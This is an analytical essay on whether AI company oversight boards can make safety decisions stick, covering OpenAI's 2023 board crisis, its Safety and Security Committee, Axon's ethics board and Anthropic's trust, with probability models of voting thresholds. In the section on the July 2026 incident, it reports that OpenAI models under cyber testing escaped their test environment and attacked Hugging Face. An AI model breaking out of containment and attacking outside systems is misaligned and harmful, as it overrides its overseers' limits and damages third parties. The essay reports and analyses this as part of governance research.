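Most of the employees who signed the letter had never seen the board's evidence, so the letter was not a judgment on it. Many of them knew Altman and may have had good reasons to want him back, but their threat would have been just as strong if every accusation in the memo had been true. The lack of money and staff support therefore seems the most important of the three explanations. It accounts for how quickly a board with a legal majority gave in, while poor communication made the directors' position worse.

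The trial did not settle whether the board should have dismissed Altman, because it concerned Musk's claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge had said she would very likely follow it.

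### Axon's vote against armed drones

Axon set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and followed some of its advice. In 2019, for example, the company agreed not to put facial recognition on its body cameras after the board recommended against it.

In the spring of 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, but only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the pilot. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a pilot would need and began to prepare a public report.

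On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser-armed drones that could be stationed in schools. The plan went far beyond the pilot that the board had rejected. Nine board members resigned a few days later. They wrote in their resignation statement that members had pleaded with the company to pull back before it made the announcement.

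Nine members resigned over Axon's decision to go around the board. Only eight board members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not opposed Axon's original plan. On June 5, three days after the announcement, Smith said that Axon was pausing the project. By then he knew that some members were leaving, but he had also faced several days of public criticism, so it's impossible to say how much the resignations influenced the decision.

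Three of the eight opponents would have had to change sides to give the pilot a majority. OpenAI's directors had no such margin when they dismissed Altman. But Axon could ignore its board without changing anyone's vote. The members could resign publicly, which damaged Axon's claim to have taken ethical advice, but they could do that only once. If Axon revived the drones a year later, the people best prepared to object would no longer be on the board.

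### Two delays that nobody fought

OpenAI's SSC has the legal power that Axon's board lacked. In 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever held up a release. In May 2026 he testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review and had met no pushback when it used its authority.

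This is the best public evidence that an AI oversight board can slow its company down. But Kolter did not name the models, and OpenAI has not published how long the delays lasted or how the members voted. His description could fit a week's wait for a missing test or three months' work on a dangerous fault. Neither would be a contested safety decision in the sense used here unless an informed member or powerful outsider objected.

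Two cases are also too few to show how executives usually react. Even if they resisted half the delays the committee requested, there would be a 25% chance that they accepted two in a row without complaint. They might also accept short delays but fight a long one.

The informal delays may be just as important. A committee member who asks for another test result can hold up a review without winning a vote, as long as management waits for the answer. The Israeli company boards described earlier also asked for more information far more often than they voted a proposal down. Asking for information suits a small committee that wants to avoid open conflict, but it gives less protection against executives who are in a hurry, because they don't have to wait for the answer.

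### The July 2026 incident

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed its most serious safety failure. It had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate damage was limited, but similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

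Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. Not For Private Gain points out that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After a related failure in early July, the company resumed testing within days.

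It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before the attack. The committee can halt a release, but these models were still being tested. It may also have had a say over the tests, since its contractual approval right covers the business's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has never published how it interprets those words.

Voting rules make no difference to a decision that never reaches the committee. With the probabilities used earlier, a committee of five voting by simple majority halts 84% of dangerous models if it hears about all of them, but 42% if it hears about only half. Requiring four votes instead of three would lower the rate less, to 53% if the committee heard about every dangerous model.

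A part-time committee needs staff to find out what the company hasn't told it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has staff to help it oversee the business. The nonprofit hired its first full-time employees only shortly before the trial. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, but a committee that depends on them still gets its evidence from the company it is supposed to check. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the business "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

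OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. This is part of the committee's job, but its members may have to judge whether they should have asked more questions themselves. In November, the company said that it now monitors its models in most uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

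### The release of Astra

The committee's next known test was Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing that summer. In August the company announced that Astra might have reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI paused much of the model's training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. Its announcements described the pause as the company's decision, and it is not publicly known whether the committee asked for it.

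Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards because the framework did not yet set out any for a model at that level. OpenAI listed several safeguards, including isolated test environments and tighter protection against theft of the model, and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

OpenAI released Astra in early September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. According to the article, the SSC has the final say over such releases, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. If the SSC does have the final say, it either approved Astra or chose not to stop it, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

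The approval could have been sound. The committee may have seen convincing evidence that the new safeguards worked, or made its approval depend on some of them. It may also have voted three to one, with a dissenter whose reasons the public would want to know. The committee publishes neither its votes nor its conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval was careful.

Paul Christiano joined the committee just after the release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took the problem. Someone with these views seems more likely than most directors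 to vote for a halt. But he is one of probably five members, and would need at least one ally unless a single vote is enough.

### A letter from three dismissed researchers

On October 8, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, addressed an open letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI advisory bodies. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside organization that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

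In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms as they understood them. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also ask OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors lasting access, and to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor.

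OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it fired them. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the decision was not about raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove.

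Outsiders can't judge these accounts without the evidence, which OpenAI has not released. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could affect the committee. Its members depend on employees to notice problems and report them accurately. If employees now think a misjudged email could end their careers, some will write less, and the committee will see fewer of the doubts that a reassuring summary leaves out. In the earlier example, a less reliable briefing did more damage than removing seats from the board.

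The law gives these employees limited protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders. Nolan quotes him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) and concludes that the three probably don't qualify. Employees who take a concern to the SSC may be better protected, although the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the business that employs them.

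Government investigators can now demand answers that the researchers could only request. By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the Hugging Face incident, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). California's attorney general, who negotiated the committee's powers, is among them and has subpoenaed OpenAI. These inquiries could also push the committee, this time toward caution.

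### How far three cases can be generalized

Outsiders learned about these three cases because a dismissal made headlines, nine people resigned and a lawyer asked Kolter a question. Outsiders don't hear about boards that drop their objections before a vote or persuade executives to fix a problem quietly. The known cases could therefore make AI boards look either weaker or stronger than they are.

These cases also can't show how the number of seats affects the outcome. The three bodies differed in size, but also in legal power, in what they were deciding and in how much their companies had to lose, and two of them belonged to the same company. The one useful comparison is within OpenAI's board in 2023, which shrank from nine directors to six. That probably made the dismissal possible, since Sutskever said he was waiting for the board to change. It does not explain the reversal, because nine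 directors voting unanimously would have faced the same letter from the staff.

The 2023 case is good evidence that a legal majority can be too weak to keep a decision in force. A decision to halt a release may not collapse in the same way, because employees could carry on with other work and keep their shares, whereas replacing a chief executive requires them to work for someone new. A long halt that threatened the company's value might still provoke a revolt.

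Employees might also take the board's side. The three dismissed researchers say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That is a much smaller share of the company than signed the 2023 letter, and signing a petition is less risky than threatening to resign. But a committee that halted a model would start with some support among employees, whose opposition defeated the board in 2023.

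## Which rules keep a decision from being reversed?

A board that has halted a model can vote on the halt again, and people who want the model released will keep asking it to. The halt must survive every such vote, and its chances depend on how many members must vote to lift it and how often opponents can call for a new vote.

Suppose a committee of five has halted a model and, under pressure, each member independently votes to lift the halt with probability 0.5. The chance of lifting it is 50% if that takes three votes and 19% if it takes four. If opponents of the halt can force three independent ballots, the chance that it ends rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 88%, under the three-vote rule and 1 − 0.8125³, or 46%, under the four-vote rule.

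| Votes needed to lift the halt | Lifted at the first vote | Lifted within three votes | Lifted within 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| 4 | 19% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 3% | 9% | 32% |

A four-vote rule protects a decision against three reversal attempts about as well as a three-vote rule protects it against one. If opponents can force a vote every week, they will probably reverse the decision within three months, even under the four-vote rule.

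The table overstates the danger because real votes are not independent. A member who has refused twice will probably refuse a third time, and if nobody ever changed position, the 12th vote would have the same result as the first. But opponents of the decision will tend to ask again when something has changed, such as a rival's release or a bad quarter, and each change gives members a new reason to reconsider.

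The figures in the table don't depend on whether the model is dangerous. If the halt was a false alarm and members can't tell, the four-vote rule keeps a safe model off the market through all three votes more than half the time, compared with one time in eight under the three-vote rule. A safe model is less likely to stay halted if new tests make its safety clear. With the probabilities used earlier, each member votes to lift a halt on a safe model with probability 0.8. The committee lifts the halt within three votes 98% of the time under the four-vote rule, but only 70% of the time under unanimity.

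### When today's decision becomes the next default

In the repeated votes above, members consider only what they want now, but they may also consider how today's choice will affect later votes, as the deadlocked directors described earlier do. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia modeled this in *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (2008). Members of their central-bank committee only sometimes agree on the interest rate, and they know that today's choice will be the default at the next meeting. They may therefore refuse a change that suits current conditions, and the rate stays close to where it was.

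Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper studied the same problem more generally in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016). They found that people with almost identical preferences can vote as if they were opponents.

Suppose it takes four votes out of five to lift a halt, and also four to impose a new one. Two members are cautious and two are keen to release the model. This month everyone agrees that release would be slightly better, and the cautious members value it at 1, compared with 0 for keeping the halt. But there is an even chance that testers will find a flaw next month. The cautious members would then value having the model on the market at −4, while the keen members would still want it there and could block a new halt. If the cautious members vote to lift the halt now, they can expect

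1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −4) = −0.5.

If they keep the halt for a month and lift it only if no flaw appears, their expected payoff is 0 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. They therefore vote to keep the halt, even though they dislike it today.

If three votes could impose a new halt, and the fifth member would cast the third after testers found a flaw, the cautious members could lift the current halt without much risk. Lifting it would be worth 1.5 to them, because they would benefit from release now and could still stop the model later. Making halts easy to impose can therefore make members more willing to lift them.

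The keen members have the opposite problem. They might accept a two-week pause to check a suspicious result, but if ending it takes four votes, they may fear that two colleagues will keep it going for months. They would then vote against the pause.

### A higher threshold for lifting than for halting

A five-member board can require three votes to impose a halt and four to lift it. If the halt passes by three votes to two, opponents must win over two of its three supporters to lift it, instead of the one they would need if three votes were enough.

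If two members of a five-member board can impose a halt and a simple majority can lift it, the other three members can lift it minutes later. To prevent this, the votes needed to impose a halt and the votes needed to lift it must add up to more than the number of members. If two of the five can impose a halt, lifting it must therefore take at least four votes.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may not have voting rules that keep its decisions from being reversed. If Delaware's default rule lets two of its members decide for all five, one pair could halt a model at one meeting and a different pair could lift the halt at the next, depending on who attended.

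With a higher threshold for lifting a halt, two members can keep it in force against the wishes of the other three. A board could limit this problem by lowering the threshold over time. It might require four votes to lift a halt in its first two months, when the company is likely to push hardest to resume, and three after that. By then the board should have better evidence, and a halt that only two members still support is more likely to be a false alarm.

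### Waiting periods and new evidence

A waiting period between votes limits how often opponents can try to reverse a decision. In the earlier example, under a four-vote rule, a committee that can vote every week lifts a halt within 12 weeks 92% of the time. If it must wait four weeks between votes, that falls to 46%.

Many clubs and associations already have rules that make decisions harder to reverse. *Robert's Rules of Order*, an American manual of meeting procedure, lets a majority of those voting cancel an earlier decision if members received notice of the motion beforehand. Without notice, it takes two-thirds of the votes or a majority of the entire membership. This makes it harder for a faction to reverse a decision when its opponents are away, though the faction can still try again at later meetings.

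A strict waiting period before a halt can be reversed keeps a safe model off the market for weeks, even if the committee discovers on the second day that a test was faulty. An exception for obvious mistakes would help, but opponents of the halt would then argue that every disputed test was an obvious mistake. A waiting period also would not have saved the 2023 decision to dismiss Sam Altman, because OpenAI's employees could have left while the board waited.

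A board can also refuse to reconsider a decision to halt unless someone presents new evidence. US federal courts have a similar rule for civil cases. A party who wants to reopen a final judgment because of new evidence must normally ask within a year, and must show that reasonable effort would not have uncovered the evidence in time. On an AI board, requiring new evidence would spare members from repeating the same argument.

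But the company would produce most of the new evidence, and it can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing any one safety test by luck. If the company runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The board would need to see all 20 results or specify in advance which test would count. It would also have to decide who judges whether evidence is new. If a simple majority decides, three members who want to lift the halt can declare almost anything new. An outside evaluator with that power could veto lifting the halt.

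The rule also makes it hard for the board to correct a misreading of the original evidence. New evidence may never appear, and the halt could then continue even after most members recognized the error.

### Expiry dates and stand-ins

A halt can expire after a fixed time unless the board renews it. This prevents a halt from lasting through neglect and may persuade hesitant members to support one, but it means that those who want the halt to continue must win another vote. When all five members vote, requiring three votes to renew a halt has the same effect as requiring three to lift it. But if one member is away and the other four are each equally likely to vote either way, a halt that stands until three members lift it survives 69% of the time. A halt that needs three votes for renewal survives 31% of the time, because a tie ends it.

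Dziuda and Loeper found that, under fairly mild conditions, people are better off when their decisions expire automatically. Today's decision then no longer sets the next default, so members can vote for what they want now. For an AI board, it would be safer to put the expiry date on the permission to release a model than on the halt. In the example with two cautious members, a one-month permission would let them approve the release at once. If testers then found a flaw, the model would come off the market when the month ended unless four members voted to keep it there.

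An expiring permission suits some releases better than others. A company can stop serving a model from its own computers, although customers who built products on it would suffer. It can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. It also can't undo the harm if someone used the model to design a weapon in the first week.

Naming alternates in advance to vote when members are away solves the problem of absences more directly. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has alternates for the regional bank presidents who vote on it, and Delaware's corporation statute allows a board to name alternates for its committees. If alternates fill every absence, an expiring halt in the example above stays in place half the time instead of 31% of the time.

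The drawback of alternates is that whoever picks them can affect the result. The choice would be hard at OpenAI because Delaware's statute requires alternates to be directors, and the only Foundation directors without a seat on the board of the business, Kolter and Christiano, already sit on the SSC. Any alternate from the current board would therefore also be a director of the company that wants to release the model. If Kolter missed a meeting, a banker or Altman could take his place, unless the Foundation excluded them.

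### Who can change the voting rule?

None of these protections works if the people they restrain can remove them. Suppose a board's bylaws require four votes to lift a halt but only three to amend the bylaws. Three members can lower the threshold to three and then lift the halt, perhaps at the same meeting.

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson describe a constitution as two numbers, the votes needed to pass an ordinary decision and the votes needed to change that threshold. In their model, members judge a rule by the decisions they expect it to produce, so someone who expects to want change often will prefer a low threshold. A constitution is self-stable if no alternative to its ordinary voting rule would get enough votes to replace that rule.

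Suppose three of five members want a three-vote rule for lifting halts and two want a four-vote rule. If the current rule is four votes and amending it takes three, the rule will not last. If amending it takes four, the rule will stay, because only three members want to change it. If one of those three is then replaced by someone who prefers the four-vote rule, the rule becomes secure under either procedure. A rule's stability therefore depends on the members, and an appointment can undermine a rule that nobody has proposed to change.

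Barberà and Jackson proved that every group has at least one self-stable constitution, but that some groups have none if the same threshold must apply to both ordinary decisions and rule changes. This is a reason for an AI board to set a separate, higher threshold for changing its own rules. However, a higher threshold also makes a bad rule harder to correct. For example, three founding members who expect to support halts could adopt a rule that binds all later members unless five vote to change it.

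Even a separate threshold can fail if a majority decides what the rules mean. The US Senate once needed 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a president's nominee, and its written rules required two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. In November 2013, senators got around both requirements by voting 52 to 48 to reinterpret the rule so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominees. In 2017, another majority extended this to Supreme Court nominees. A majority on a private board could reinterpret its rules in the same way if no court or regulator can object.

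A company can also change who may vote without changing the voting rule. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In December 2025 the brand's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced a nine-year limit on board service. The board and its parent had been in open conflict, and the limit removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, without a vote on any of the issues they disagreed about. Magnum presented the limit as good governance, which term limits often are.

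### OpenAI's duty to warn California

The OpenAI Foundation must notify the California Attorney General before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority. The notice gives him time to object in private, tell the public or go to court, but the memorandum gives him no explicit power to veto the change.

It also doesn't set the length of the notice. For four other kinds of change, including a new owner for the business or an amendment to its stated mission, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice. That period doesn't start until the attorney general has all the relevant facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A change to the committee's power to halt a model has none of these safeguards, so an email the evening before might count as advance notice.

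The contract that gives the committee its approval right over the business has even weaker protection. OpenAI must send the attorney general any material amendment "promptly", which seems to allow it to send the amendment after making it. If an amendment also changed the committee's authority, the duty to give advance notice would presumably apply, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the authority had changed.

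If the Foundation raised the number of votes needed for a halt from two to four, the committee would have the same authority on paper but would use it much less often. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this was a material change to the committee's authority. Lifting a particular halt clearly isn't a material change, so OpenAI doesn't have to tell the attorney general before the committee reverses itself.

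The two sides could also agree to weaken the memorandum. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation. The committee's protection would then depend on whether the attorney general at the time was willing to refuse.

AI companies usually don't have to give anyone notice before a change. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days of making them. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have five business days to send an updated framework to regulators. In both cases outsiders learn of the change after the company has decided, and neither requirement concerns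 a board's voting rules.

### Overruling or ending Anthropic's trust

Changing the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could undo a halt that the trust's directors had voted for. Anthropic deliberately allowed for such changes. In 2023 its lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trustees could agree to amendments with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree to amendments with the directors. As "a kind of failsafe", a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The share of votes required would grow over time, because the lawyers expected commitment to become more necessary as the technology became more powerful.

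This arrangement balances the same two errors as the rules for lifting a halt. If nobody could overrule the trustees, a mistaken or self-interested group of five could control the company indefinitely, but if investors could overrule them easily, the trust would fail when a safety decision cost a lot of money. A rising threshold is a sensible compromise, but outsiders could judge it only if they knew the actual thresholds.

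For years, outsiders knew little about the rules protecting Anthropic's trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about an early version of the certificate, reported that it set a voting threshold for changing the trust's terms, which the writer found only slightly reassuring. The certificate had changed by October 2026, and loops found nothing in it that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, made the same complaint about undisclosed terms four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

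According to Lichtenberg, the trust's stock, unlike the founders' special share, has no expiration date in the prospectus. But KSL reports that the prospectus also provides for the possibility that the trust's stock will go away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained that stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, though these are loose enough that they offer only a modest safeguard.

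For its public offering, Anthropic also planned a special class of employee stock to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The prospectus bars the co-founders from holding this Class E stock and limits it to what Anthropic describes as "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as "specified protections".

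If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, outside investors can presumably no longer do so on their own. That would be a large change from the 2023 terms, and it would take this power from the group with the most obvious financial reason to end a halt. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, also finds the structure very hard to change because several parties must agree.

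How well this protects a halt depends on the employees. They own stock too, so they would lose money if a halt lowered its price. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive within three days. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to a safety decision, since many joined because of the company's stated mission, but nobody has tested this. In any case, overruling the trust would be slow and public, and executives would find it easier to end a halt by persuading one of the trust's four directors to change sides.

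### Proposals for AI boards

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, is one of the few detailed guides for companies that want to set up such a board. It covers five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The guide lists options for each and discusses how they might affect the board's ability to reduce risk, but doesn't recommend a single design.

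Legal structure matters most in keeping a board's decision from being reversed. If a board exists only because of a company policy, management can withdraw the policy, whatever vote the board requires to lift a halt. Axon's ethics board had this weakness. If the board's power comes from a contract or the company's charter, executives need someone else's agreement to change it. The board's resources, which Schuett and colleagues ask about, also matter, because a board without its own staff must rely on the company to tell it whether the reasons for a halt still apply.

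More recent proposals have focused on who can end the whole arrangement. Fortune described a 2026 paper on "mission guardians", bodies that protect a company's purpose from its investors. The paper rated Anthropic's model above OpenAI's but concluded that neither company had resolved the conflict between mission and profit. The main difference it identified was that, under the rules at the time, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's role. That power could help check an unaccountable board. It may also increase the risk of missing a hazard, depending on how large the supermajority must be and whether investors can use the power during a halt.

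A company could meet both concerns by delaying the effect of any rule change. If investors or founders voted to weaken an oversight board, the new rules could apply only to models the board had not yet considered. A halt already in force would continue under the old rules until the board lifted it. The company could still remove a board that had become unreasonable, but it could not do so to release the model in dispute. loops has asked Anthropic to take a simpler step and publish the trust agreement and the related voting agreement, so that people outside the company can see who can change the rules.
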